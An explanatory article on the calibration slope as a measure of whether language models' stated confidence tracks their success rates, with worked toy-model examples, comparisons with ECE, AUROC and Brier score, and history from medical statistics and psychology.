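# Calibration slope as a measure of whether stated confidence tracks outcomes in language models

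## What does a calibration slope measure?

A calibration slope is the slope of a straight line fitted between how confident a forecaster is and how often that forecaster turns out to be right. Statisticians use it to check medical risk scores, and psychologists have used a close relative of it on people. Researchers now ask the same thing of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model can write, next to its answer, a probability that the answer is right. If that number rises by ten points whenever the real chance of success rises by ten points, the slope is 1. If the number stays put while the chance of success changes, the slope is 0. (One can predict confidence from success or success from confidence; the worked example below predicts confidence from success.)

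Stated confidence, also called verbalised confidence, is the probability that a model writes in its answer. It differs from the internal probabilities the model uses to pick its next word, which users of many commercial models cannot see.

### Asking for the number and scoring it

A prompt is enough to get a stated confidence from a model. The simplest version in *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) asks for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct ..." and forbids further commentary. A two-stage version asks for the guess first and the probability in a second turn. Another version asks for several guesses with a probability for each, and keeps the most likely one. With GPT-3.5 on science questions, asking for four guesses instead of one cut the expected calibration error, a standard measure defined below, from 0.234 to 0.065.

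Confidence scales also differ. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very hard questions, uses 0% to 100%. The prompts in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) include a scale from 0.0 to 1.0 and one from 0 to 10, and larger models' confidence varied less from one wording to the next. For multiple-choice questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had models put a probability on every option, rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1 where necessary, and used the favoured option's probability as the model's confidence.

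A program then has to extract the number from the reply, which can fail. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven small downloadable models for a letter, a comma and a whole number. Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters followed this format in only 27.7% of its replies, although a less strict parser recovered a usable confidence from 71.6%. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) includes a prompt variant in its confidence averages only if at least 80% of the replies can be parsed. Replies without a readable number are dropped from the data, and they may differ from the replies that remain.

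The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Multiple-choice answers can be scored by checking the chosen letter against an answer key. Free-text answers require a judgment about whether two phrasings mean the same thing. Tian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to make that judgment because exact matching would have marked too many good answers wrong. A single attempt gives only a 0 or a 1, so the model's success rate on an item, meaning the probability that it answers correctly, has to come from repeated attempts or from the way the item was built.

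### Calibration and the reliability diagram

Calibration means agreement between confidence and frequency. Of the answers to which a calibrated model attaches 70%, 70% are right. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, write the condition as

Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C,

where C is the stated confidence and Z the outcome. It applies to a collection of answers, since a single answer is simply right or wrong.

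Calibration is separate from accuracy. Among the fifteen models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, at 82.7%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ranked as the best calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* bases its calibration ranking on the Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome. The Brier score is not a pure measure of calibration, because it also rewards a model for giving higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

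Calibration is usually shown in a reliability diagram, or calibration plot. Each point represents a bin of answers with similar stated confidence, such as 0.6 to 0.7. The horizontal axis shows the bin's mean confidence, and the vertical axis shows the share of its answers that are correct. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

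In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), untrained volunteers said they were completely certain of 22.4% of their answers, and 85% of those answers were right. On a calibration diagram, this gives a point at a confidence of 1.0 and an accuracy of 0.85, which is 0.15 below the diagonal. It also helps to know how many answers each point represents. Shen found a median stated confidence between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on every task, so a diagram for those models has most of its data near the right-hand edge.

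### Level, slope and discrimination

People use "well calibrated" loosely for several properties that can come apart.

Level describes whether confidence is too high or too low on average. It is measured by overconfidence, which is mean stated confidence minus the share of answers that are right. Across the eleven models that Michael and colleagues studied, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, so overconfidence was nine percentage points.

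The calibration slope measures how much a model's stated confidence rises on items where it is more likely to succeed.

Discrimination is how well a model's confidence ranks its right answers above its wrong ones, regardless of the specific values. A model that gave a confidence of 0.52 to every right answer and 0.51 to every wrong one would discriminate perfectly.

Suppose three models answer the same three items, and each model has a success rate of 0.2 on the hard item, 0.5 on the middle one and 0.8 on the easy one. Half of all answers are right. The models differ only in the confidence they state.

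| | Hard item (0.2) | Middle item (0.5) | Easy item (0.8) | Overconfidence | Slope | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 1/3 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Model C | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

Model A's confidence is always 0.9, so its slope is 0. From the hard item to the easy one, Model B's confidence rises by 0.2 while the success rate rises by 0.6, so its slope is 0.2/0.6, or 1/3. Model C's confidence rises by 0.6, so its slope is 1, but it is 20 percentage points overconfident on every item. The last columns show the two measures that papers on language models report most often, and B and C have the same values on both.

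Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. Model B's gaps are 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and Model C's are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Both average 0.2, so ECE doesn't show that the gap varies across bins for B but not for C, a difference that the slope reflects. *Humanity's Last Exam* uses a variant that squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root. This variant gives 0.26 for B and 0.20 for C, but a model that stated 0.76 confidence on every item would also score 0.26, with a slope of 0.

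ECE can be zero even when the slope is 0. A model that wrote 0.5 on all three items would have an ECE of zero, because half its answers are right. Tian and colleagues give the example of a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50%, and Wang and colleagues note more generally that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy gives an ECE of zero. Such a model meets the definition of calibration, but its confidence gives a user no way to choose between its answers.

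AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, and Shen proves that any strictly increasing rescaling leaves it unchanged. For example, if we triple the distance of each of Model B's confidences from 0.7, we get Model C's. The slope triples, but AUROC stays at 0.77.

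These measures can differ widely for the same model. In Shen's tests, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters got 89.2% right on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. Its ECE was a modest 0.068, but its AUROC was 0.509, so its confidence was almost no help in identifying which answers were wrong.

### Where the measure comes from

The statistical version goes back to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox. As Austin and Steyerberg (2019) describe the method, one regresses the yes-or-no outcome on the log odds of the predicted probability. In symbols,

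log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b · log(c / (1 − c)),

where c is the prediction, P the probability that the event happens, a the intercept and b the slope. Here the outcome is predicted from the confidence, the reverse of the worked example. If a is 0 and b is 1, the predictions need no correction.

Cox used the word "spread" for what b measures, rather than "calibration", according to the history in Stevens and Poppe (2020), *Validation of clinical prediction models*. Stevens and Poppe would like to retire the term "calibration slope" because predictions can be badly off even when the slope is 1. To show this, they took a rule for predicting the difference between blood pressure in the clinic and at home, and added 30 mm Hg to every prediction. The altered rule overestimated the difference for every patient, but its slope was still 1.015. Model C has the same defect. Stevens and Poppe also found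 that, of 33 medical validation papers from 2016 and 2017 that used the term, 17 reported the slope as the only measure of calibration. The standard advice, which Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) also give in *Calibration*, is to report the intercept with the slope.

Engineers use the same equation to correct confidence scores, a method called Platt scaling. They fit a and b on answers with known outcomes, then apply the formula to later scores. Temperature scaling is a simpler method that divides the log odds by a constant, which changes the slope but adds no intercept. In Shen's results, the smallest Gemma model answered 25.5% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly and started with an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE only to 0.262, because dividing positive log odds by a positive number can't bring a confidence below one half. Platt scaling has an intercept that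 can do so, and it reduced the ECE to 0.030. Neither method changed the AUROC, which was 0.516.

Psychologists arrived at a slope by another route. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 500 general-knowledge questions with two options each, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants, and asked for a probability between 0.5 and 1.0 that the chosen option was right. They fixed the difficulty in advance from the facts themselves: the closer the two populations, distances or dates, the harder the question. The subjects got 81.4% of the easier half right and 57.8% of the harder half. For each subject, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff then computed

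(mean confidence on easy items − mean confidence on hard items) / (share right on easy items − share right on hard items).

They called this ratio sensitivity to difficulty. Its ideal value is 1, and it is 0 for someone whose answers don't change with difficulty. This is the slope from the worked example, drawn through two points.

Twelve untrained volunteers had an average ratio of 0.37. Fifteen people whom the researchers had earlier trained with feedback on their calibration averaged 0.30, which was not significantly different. Eight experts on probability judgement, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, reached 0.60. However, the experts had overcorrected and were underconfident by 6.8 points, while the untrained group was overconfident by 5.7. The trained group had the smallest calibration error of the three, despite its low ratio. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected this was luck,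 because the test happened to be about as hard as the training material, so the confidence levels learned in training still fitted.

### Why a threshold needs the slope as well as the average

Many practical uses of stated confidence rely on a threshold, with software accepting answers above it and passing the rest to a person. Even when confidence ranks answers well, the threshold may not correspond to the probability the user intends. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk with similar AUROCs, 0.771 and 0.776. If everyone above the customary threshold of 20% risk is treated, the well-calibrated model selects 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the other overestimates risk and selects 206.

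Subtracting a model's average overconfidence recovers the true success rates only if the model is overconfident by the same amount on every item. This is the case for Model C, where subtracting 0.2 leaves the true rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The same subtraction turns Model B's stated confidences into 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. A user who wants at least a 70% chance of a right answer would then reject every item, including the one the model gets right 80% of the time. A user who would settle for 40% would accept the item it gets right only 20% of the time. Subtracting 0.4 from Model A's confidences gives 0.5 for every item, so any threshold accepts all of its answers or none.

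Average overconfidence also depends on the mix of questions. With a slope of s, it grows by (1 − s) points for each point the success rate falls. Model B is 40 points overconfident on a batch of hard items and not overconfident on a batch of easy ones, whereas Model C is 20 points overconfident on both. A correction learned on one batch carries over to another only if the slope is 1.

Wang and colleagues found this problem in a model whose training had rewarded it for calibrated confidence. The training lowered ECE, but between an easier mathematics benchmark and a harder one, accuracy dropped by 39.1% and mean confidence by only 9.7%. An offset fitted to the easier benchmark would therefore have left confidence far too high on the harder one. Shen found that a threshold chosen on one task did not transfer to another, and had to set a separate threshold for each.

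## What do slopes of 1 and 0 mean, and does it matter which variable is regressed on which?

The line in the three-item example predicts confidence from the success rate, and Cox's equation does the reverse. The two lines usually have different slopes on the same data. Model B's slope is 1/3 in the first direction and 3 in the second.

### One covariance, two slopes

Let C be the confidence a model states on an item and p its success rate on that item. The variance, Var, is the average squared distance of a quantity from its own mean. The covariance, Cov(C, p), is the average product of the two distances, so it is positive when C and p rise together. Then

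responsiveness slope = Cov(C, p) / Var(p),

recalibration slope = Cov(C, p) / Var(C).

For Model B, the covariance is 0.02, the variance of the success rates is 0.06 and the variance of the confidences is 0.0067. Dividing 0.02 by each variance gives 1/3 and 3.

A researcher who already knows how hard the items are, and wants to know whether the model's stated confidence changes with difficulty, needs the responsiveness slope. The recalibration slope is for a user who sees only the stated confidence. When Model B's confidence goes from 0.7 to 0.8, that user should raise their own estimate of success by 30 percentage points.

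If C = k + s·p for constants k and s, then Cov(C, p) = s·Var(p), and the responsiveness slope is s. The slope is therefore 1 when confidence responds fully, moving one for one with success, whatever the value of k. The slope is 0 when confidence never changes, or changes in a way unrelated to success, because the covariance is then 0.

| Value | Responsiveness slope | Recalibration slope |
|---|---|---|
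| Above 1 | Confidence moves more than the success rate | Differences in confidence understate differences in success |
| 1 | Confidence moves one for one with the success rate | Ten more points of confidence go with ten more points of success |
| Between 0 and 1 | Confidence moves the right way, but by less than the success rate | Differences in confidence exaggerate differences in success |
| 0 | Confidence shows no straight-line response | Confidence gives no straight-line guide to success |
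| Below 0 | Confidence is higher on items the model is more likely to fail | Higher confidence goes with fewer right answers |

The two slopes always have the same sign because they share a numerator. A responsiveness slope above 1 can arise when a model states only 0 or 1 as its confidence. If it states 0 on items where its success rate is 0.3 and 1 on items where the rate is 0.7, the responsiveness slope is 1/0.4, or 2.5, and the recalibration slope is 0.4. Negative slopes are rarer, but someone who notices one can still use the model's confidence by treating higher values as a sign of a lower success rate.

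In practice, researchers often have a single outcome Z for each item, 0 or 1, in place of p. Putting Z on the vertical axis leaves the slope unchanged on average, because the outcomes on an item average out to its success rate. Putting Z on the horizontal axis changes the slope a great deal. Since Z has only two values, the slope becomes the mean confidence on right answers minus the mean confidence on wrong ones. Medical researchers call this the Yates slope, and *Effects of Different Missing Data Imputation Techniques*, a study of diabetes risk models in South Africa, treats higher values as better. Model C's confidence moves one for one with its success rate, yet its Yates slope is only 0.24 (0.82 minus 0.58), so judging that slope against a target of 1 would be badly misleading.

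### Why both slopes are rarely 1

Multiplying the two slopes gives

Cov(C, p)² / (Var(p) · Var(C)) = r²,

where r is the correlation between confidence and success rate. The square of a correlation can't exceed 1. With r = 0.6 the product is 0.36, so both slopes could be 0.6, or one could be 1 and the other 0.36, but they can't both be 1.

Both slopes equal 1 only when r² is 1, which puts all the points on a straight line, and the two variances are equal, which makes that line's slope 1. Confidence then equals the success rate plus a constant, as it does for Model C. If that constant is positive, the model is overconfident on every item even though both slopes are 1.

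The slopes can also be written with standard deviations (SD, the square root of the variance):

responsiveness slope = r · SD(C) / SD(p),

recalibration slope = r · SD(p) / SD(C).

Each one mixes how closely confidence follows success with how widely it spreads. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) pulls these apart for the Brier score. It splits the score into a term for mismatched spread, a term for imperfect correlation and a term for the difference in means. The same algebra works on the mean squared gap between C and p:

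(SD(C) − SD(p))² + 2 · SD(C) · SD(p) · (1 − r) + (mean C − mean p)².

Model B's mean squared gap is 0.067, of which 0.027 comes from its narrow spread and 0.040 from its level. Correlation adds nothing to the gap because it is perfect. Model C's gap is 0.040, all of it from level.

The formula also shows that a forecaster should aim for a recalibration slope of 1 rather than a responsiveness slope of 1. For a given correlation, the gap is smallest when SD(C) = r · SD(p). At that spread, the recalibration slope is 1 and the responsiveness slope is r². A model with imperfect information about its own chances therefore scores best with a responsiveness slope below 1.

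### Calibrated, but barely responsive

In the extreme case, a model always states its average success rate, which *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) calls a climatological forecast. This model is calibrated, but its responsiveness slope is 0. Its recalibration slope is undefined (0/0) because you can't estimate a slope from points that all have the same confidence.

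Between this model and a perfect one lies a whole range of calibrated models. Since their answers with confidence C have an average success rate of C, Cov(C, p) = Var(C). The recalibration slope is then exactly 1, and

responsiveness slope of a calibrated model = Var(C) / Var(p).

This ratio is the share of the variation in success rates that the model's confidence picks up. It can't be more than 1.

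Model D can recognise the hard item but can't tell the middle item from the easy one. It states a confidence of 0.2 on the hard item and 0.65 on the other two, whose success rates of 0.5 and 0.8 average 0.65. Model D is calibrated, so its responsiveness slope is the variance of its confidence divided by the variance of the success rates, or 0.045/0.06 = 0.75. It is overconfident by 15 percentage points on the middle item and underconfident by 15 on the easy one. A user who sees only the confidences can't find these errors, because the answers marked 0.65 are right 65% of the time.

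A responsiveness slope below 1 can therefore mean either that the model lacks information about which items it will get right, as Model D does, or that it has the information but states its confidence within too narrow a range, as Model B does. The recalibration slope distinguishes the two cases here, since it is 1 for Model D and 3 for Model B.

### Noise in the stated confidence

Now suppose that a model's confidence is correct on average for each item but comes with a random error e. The error has a mean of zero and a variance of σ², and it is unrelated to p:

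C = p + e.

The error drops out of the covariance, which is simply Var(p), so the responsiveness slope is 1. But the error does add to the variance of C. The recalibration slope is therefore

Var(p) / (Var(p) + σ²),

which is less than 1 whenever there is any noise.

Model E is an example. Its confidence is 0.15 too high half the time and 0.15 too low the other half, so its stated confidence is 0.05 or 0.35 on the hard item, 0.35 or 0.65 on the middle item, and 0.65 or 0.95 on the easy item. Its average confidence on each item equals the model's accuracy on that item. But when its answers are grouped by confidence, those marked 0.95 are right 80% of the time and those marked 0.05 are right 20% of the time, while those marked 0.35 and 0.65 are right as often as stated. The recalibration slope is 0.06/0.0825, or 0.73.

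Model E's error has a variance of 0.0225, which is realistic for people. Merkle's *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* cites estimates between 0.015 and 0.03 from experiments in which people chose between two answers and stated their confidence. With the success rates of the three-item example, a variance of 0.015 would give a recalibration slope of 0.80, and a variance of 0.03 would give a slope of 0.67.

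Language models tend to state round numbers, which is a visible source of such error. In LifeEval, a test built by Michael and colleagues, a model guesses a person's age at death and states the probability that the guess falls within a given number of years. Round numbers made up 91.4% of the confidences from the ordinary chat models and 61.1% of those from the models marketed for reasoning. Rounding to the nearest tenth, however, adds a variance of only roughly 0.0008, which would lower the recalibration slope in the three-item example to about 0.99. The effect could be larger for a model that uses just two or three numbers.

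Noise added when a model reports its confidence lowers the recalibration slope, but noise in the evidence the model has about its chances lowers the responsiveness slope instead, if the model corrects for it. Suppose Model E's figures were only internal estimates, and the model corrected for their error by moving each one towards the average before writing it down. With the right amount of correction, the written confidences would have a recalibration slope of 1 and a responsiveness slope of 0.73.

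The difference affects whether averaging repeated answers will help. If reporting errors are independent from one reply to the next, averaging several replies removes much of the error. Averaging four of Model E's replies would raise its recalibration slope from 0.73 to 0.91. Averaging does not help a model that writes the same poorly informed number every time.

### Over- and underconfidence in the same data

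Psychologists used both directions of regression before anyone applied them to language models. Studies of how people revise their opinions plotted stated probabilities against objective ones and generally found people too cautious, while calibration studies plotted the share of right answers against stated confidence and generally found people overconfident. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data by changing the method of analysis. They then produced both effects together in a model that adds random error when people state their true judgements as numbers.

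Model E reproduces only half of this, because its responsiveness slope is 1. The other half appears when errors would push the stated confidence past the ends of the scale. Suppose Model F has an error of +0.3 or −0.3, and writes 0 when the sum would be below 0 and 1 when it would be above 1. It then writes 0 or 0.5 on the hard item, 0.2 or 0.8 on the middle item, and 0.5 or 1 on the easy item.

Model F's mean confidence and overall accuracy are both 0.5. Grouping its answers by item gives average confidences of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, against success rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The model looks slightly too cautious, with a responsiveness slope of 0.83. Grouping the same answers by confidence makes it look strongly overconfident at the top of the scale, with a recalibration slope of 0.44. The answers it marks as certain are right 80% of the time, and those it marks 0.8 are right half the time.

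In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) describe the same mechanism for two-choice questions, where confidence runs from 0.5 to 1. Errors at the ends of this scale can go only one way, so random error rotates the calibration curve around a point near 0.75. As a result, people who claim certainty are right less than 100% of the time even if their underlying judgements are unbiased. A model built on random error typically deviated by only 0.03 from the calibration curve for almost 40,000 responses from their laboratory.

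Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, accepted the point about the two lines but rejected the conclusion. They argued that if data look overconfident with one choice of axes and underconfident with the other, the index of overconfidence, such as the slope, is unsuitable. Mean confidence minus overall accuracy is the same whichever variable goes on which axis. Harvey (1997) similarly complained that people who explained overconfidence as a regression effect seemed to mean something different by "overconfidence" from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain.

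Brenner and colleagues also had data that are hard to explain by random error. They gave 39 students a short personality profile and asked them to predict how people with that profile had answered a series of two-choice questions. Average confidence was 72.1% and average accuracy was 59.6%. Error with a mean of zero can create a gap between the averages only because confidence can't go below 0.5, the bottom of the scale. With a normally distributed error of the size that Merkle cites, that effect adds at most about seven points, and only for someone whose true probability is 0.5 on every question, so more than five of the 12.5 points would remain unexplained.

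Erev and colleagues' argument implies that a tilted calibration curve does not prove that a person or model misjudges its chances, since noise tilts the curve too. A large gap between mean confidence and accuracy is better evidence of misjudgment, because it is much harder to explain by noise. The cause of the tilt may not matter much to someone relying on the stated confidence. Brenner and colleagues imagine a client whose lawyer is 99% sure of winning, and who then learns that the lawyer wins only 75% of such cases. The client has reason to be upset whether the 99% came from bias or from noise.

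The hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence is larger on hard items than on easy ones, belongs to the same debate. Merkle shows that

Cov(accuracy, overconfidence) = Cov(accuracy, confidence) − Var(accuracy).

Dividing the right-hand side by Var(accuracy) gives the responsiveness slope minus 1, so the hard-easy effect is the same as a responsiveness slope below 1. Merkle points out that a person who fills in confidence figures without reading the questions will show the effect. Model D will also show it, even though it is calibrated.

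*Overconfidence over the lifespan* says the hard-easy effect appears whenever the correlation between performance and people's estimates of it is below 1. That is slightly too strong. Model E has a correlation of 0.85 but doesn't show the effect, because the extra spread in its confidences offsets the imperfect correlation. Merkle's exact condition for the effect is that r · SD(C) is less than SD(p).

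Michael and colleagues apply this argument to language models. They call regression to the mean the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect, and they expected models to show the effect if the models' confidence was a noisy signal of accuracy. But noise could explain only so much on their LifeEval test, which takes the chance of success from actuarial life tables, so the measure of difficulty contains no sampling noise from the model's own answers. Random error in the confidence that a model writes would leave the responsiveness slope at 1, except near the ends of the scale. A strong hard-easy effect on such a test therefore suggests that the model's confidence really responds too little to difficulty. The model may have poor evidence about difficulty, or it may tend to write much the same number each time.

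### Two meanings of "overconfident", and the intercept

People also call predictions "overconfident" when the recalibration slope is below 1, regardless of the average, because such predictions are too extreme, that is, too high where the chance is high and too low where it is low. Van Calster and colleagues describe medical risk scores this way, and call predictions with a slope above 1 too moderate. They use log odds, which changes the slope's value but not what a slope above or below 1 means.

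By that usage, Model B is underconfident because its recalibration slope is 3, even though its confidence is 20 points too high on average and never too low on any item. Model E would be called overconfident because its slope is 0.73, even though its average confidence is exactly right. Here, "overconfidence" always means the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, and a recalibration slope below 1 means that confidence is too spread out.

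The level of confidence enters the fitted line through the intercept. If the line is p = a + b·C, then

overconfidence = (1 − b) · mean C − a.

| | Responsiveness slope | Recalibration slope (b) | Intercept (a) | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B: 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.33 | 3 | −1.6 | 0.20 |
| Model C: 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.20 |
| Model D: 0.2, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
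| Model E: success rate ± 0.15 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Model F: success rate ± 0.3, cut off at 0 and 1 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0 |

The intercept, like the slope, can't be interpreted on its own. Models B and C are equally overconfident but have very different intercepts, and Models E and F have positive intercepts without being underconfident. The intercept gives the level of over- or underconfidence directly only when b = 1, as it does for Model C. Medical statisticians therefore often report an intercept from a separate fit with the slope held at 1.

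Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease that was developed on 5,677 patients in Europe and the United States and tested on 4,888 in Innsbruck. The predicted risks in Innsbruck were both too high and too extreme, with an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 on the log-odds scale. For a patient with a predicted risk of 50%, that intercept implies a risk of about 26%.

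Stevens and Poppe give evidence that a slope can vary almost independently of the level. They used results from other researchers, who had tested a deep vein thrombosis model on each of twelve datasets after fitting it to the other eleven. Across the twelve tests, the recalibration slope had a correlation of 0.95 with the AUROC, which measures how well predictions rank patients, and 0.016 with the ratio of expected to observed cases, which measures level. The formula r · SD(p) / SD(C) suggests an explanation, because if the standard deviations stay roughly constant across datasets, most of the change in the slope has to come from r.

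### What recalibration can repair

Once someone has fitted the line, they can use it to correct the model's confidence, replacing each C with

C′ = a + b·C.

Linear recalibration multiplies C by b, the original recalibration slope, and adds an intercept that removes any average overconfidence. This multiplies the covariance of C with p by b and the variance of C by b², so the new recalibration slope is b/b, or 1. The new responsiveness slope is b times the old one, which is the product of the two original slopes, or r².

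For Model B, r² is 1. The correction −1.6 + 3C turns confidences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 into 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which are the true success rates. The responsiveness slope rises from 1/3 to 1 because Model B's original confidences were enough to tell the items apart.

For Model E, the same procedure lowers the responsiveness slope from 1 to 0.73. It moves confidences of 0.05 and 0.95 to 0.17 and 0.83, and raises the average confidence on the hard item from 0.20 to 0.28. On average, the corrected confidences match each item's difficulty less closely, but they are better predictions, with the Brier score falling from 0.2125 to 0.2064 (lower is better).

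A more flexible correction can do slightly better than a straight line. The lowest Brier score that relabelling the forecasts can reach comes from replacing each stated number with the success rate of the items that received it. *Calibeating* (2022) calls this the refinement score. For Model E, relabelling changes 0.05 to 0.20 and 0.95 to 0.80 and leaves the other two numbers unchanged, which gives a score of 0.205. Someone who knew the true success rates would score 0.19. Relabelling can't close the remaining gap because Model E writes 0.35 on both hard and middle items, and a new label for 0.35 applies to both.

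## How is the slope estimated from a model's answers?

Models A to F each had three items and known success rates. For a real model, a researcher has to choose the items, ask for confidence, score the answers, fit a line and estimate how much chance could have affected the slope.

### Choosing items and asking for confidence

The items should run from ones the model nearly always fails to ones it nearly always gets right. The standard error of the responsiveness slope, meaning the typical size of its chance error, is roughly

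s / (SD(p) · √n),

where s is the standard deviation of the confidences around the fitted line and n is the number of items. Take 100 items with known success rates and an s of 0.1. If the success rates have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.03. If their standard deviation is only 0.1, the standard error is 0.10, and the researcher would need nine times as many items to get back to 0.03.

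A set of questions can span a wide range of success rates and still include few near the middle. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. On 84.6% of the questions, the model was either right all ten times or wrong all ten times. A slope fitted to such questions mostly compares these two groups, and it shows little about whether the model's confidence would differ between a question it has a 40% chance of answering correctly and one it has a 60% chance of answering correctly. A researcher can use a first round of attempts to select questions with middling success rates, but should then measure success on fresh attempts, because some of those questions will have had middling rates by luck.

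A model can state its confidence before or after it answers, and *CALIBER* (2026) treats these as estimates of different things. Before answering, the model can only estimate how likely it is to solve the problem, which is its success rate p. Afterwards, it can estimate whether that particular answer is right, which can differ between attempts. If this second estimate were always perfect, the model would state 1 after every right answer and 0 after every wrong one. Over many attempts, its average confidence on each item would then equal p, so its responsiveness slope would be 1.

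In nearly all settings in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), confidence stated after the answer was better calibrated and more predictive than confidence stated before it. The gains were generally modest and largest in mathematics, where working through a problem gives the model new evidence about its chances of being right. Slopes estimated from the two kinds of confidence are therefore not directly comparable.

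A success rate estimated from only a few attempts is noisy, which pulls the responsiveness slope towards zero and calls for a correction.

### Fitting a straight line or a logistic curve

For the recalibration slope, the outcome Z goes on the vertical axis and the stated confidence C on the horizontal one. The simplest fit is a straight line through these points by least squares. The alternative is logistic recalibration, which is Cox's equation again:

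logit Pr(Z = 1) = α + β · logit(C),

where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)), the log odds. The Greek letters keep its coefficients apart from the a and b of the straight line. Platt scaling fits the same equation, so β is also its slope.

The two methods give different estimates on the same data. After Cacioli fine-tuned Gemma on confidence targets, the model gave a confidence of 5% on 494 test questions and 95% on 498 others. It got 22.3% of the first group right and 77.1% of the second.

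| Fit | Slope |
|---|---|
| Outcome on confidence, straight line | 0.61 |
| Outcome on confidence, log odds | 0.42 |
| Confidence on outcome, straight line | 0.49 |

The straight-line slope is the difference in accuracy divided by the difference in confidence, 0.548/0.90. The logistic slope is the same ratio calculated after converting the accuracies and confidences to log odds, 2.46/5.89.

The last row is the Yates slope, which has the single 0/1 outcome on the horizontal axis. If a share q of the answers is right, and mean confidence is m₁ on right answers and m₀ on wrong ones, then

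Cov(C, Z) = q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) and Var(Z) = q(1 − q).

The slope is therefore m₁ − m₀, which for Gemma is 0.75 − 0.26 = 0.49. *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias of some prediction model performance measures* calls it the discrimination slope. It equals the average difference in confidence over all pairs of one right and one wrong answer. AUROC uses the same pairs but depends only on which answer in each pair has the higher confidence.

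The straight-line and logistic slopes differ because log odds stretch the ends of the scale. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 raises the log odds by 0.41, while going from 0.90 to 0.99 raises them by 2.40. At any point on a logistic curve, the slope in ordinary probabilities is

β · P(1 − P) / (C(1 − C)),

where P is the fitted chance of success. With Gemma's β of 0.42, this is 0.42 at a confidence of 0.5 and 1.55 at a confidence of 0.95. Even a slope of 1 on one scale need not be 1 on the other. A model that states 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 on items with success rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 has a straight-line slope of exactly 1, but its β is 0.90.

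A straight line suits the responsiveness slope because the slope can be read directly as points of confidence per point of success. For correcting a model's confidence, a logistic curve has the advantage of staying between 0 and 1, whereas Model B's straight recalibration line, −1.6 + 3C, gives a success rate of 1.1 at a confidence of 0.9.

Both fits assume a shape that the data may not follow. Van Calster and colleagues warn that an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 do not guarantee a calibration curve close to the diagonal, so a plot should accompany the slope. They cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for a precise curve. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) avoids choosing a shape by using isotonic regression, which requires only that the fitted success rate never falls as confidence rises. It fits this curve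 on a separate set of 1,000 questions.

Separate data also matter for checking a correction. Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, tested a statistical model of appendicitis risk on children at two German hospitals. Logistic recalibration brought the slopes from 1.113 and 0.513 to about 1. This result was guaranteed because the correction was fitted and tested on the same patients, so Bateni and Abdolali call the improvement "apparent".

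The term "calibration slope" can refer to different fits. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* reports the slope of a line through ten groups of patients on the ordinary probability scale, while many other medical papers use the term for β. A reader has to check the axes before comparing two published slopes.

### Ceilings, round numbers and the confidence scale

Models' stated confidence varies little. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on exam questions, school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of the questions, and 79% of those answers were right.

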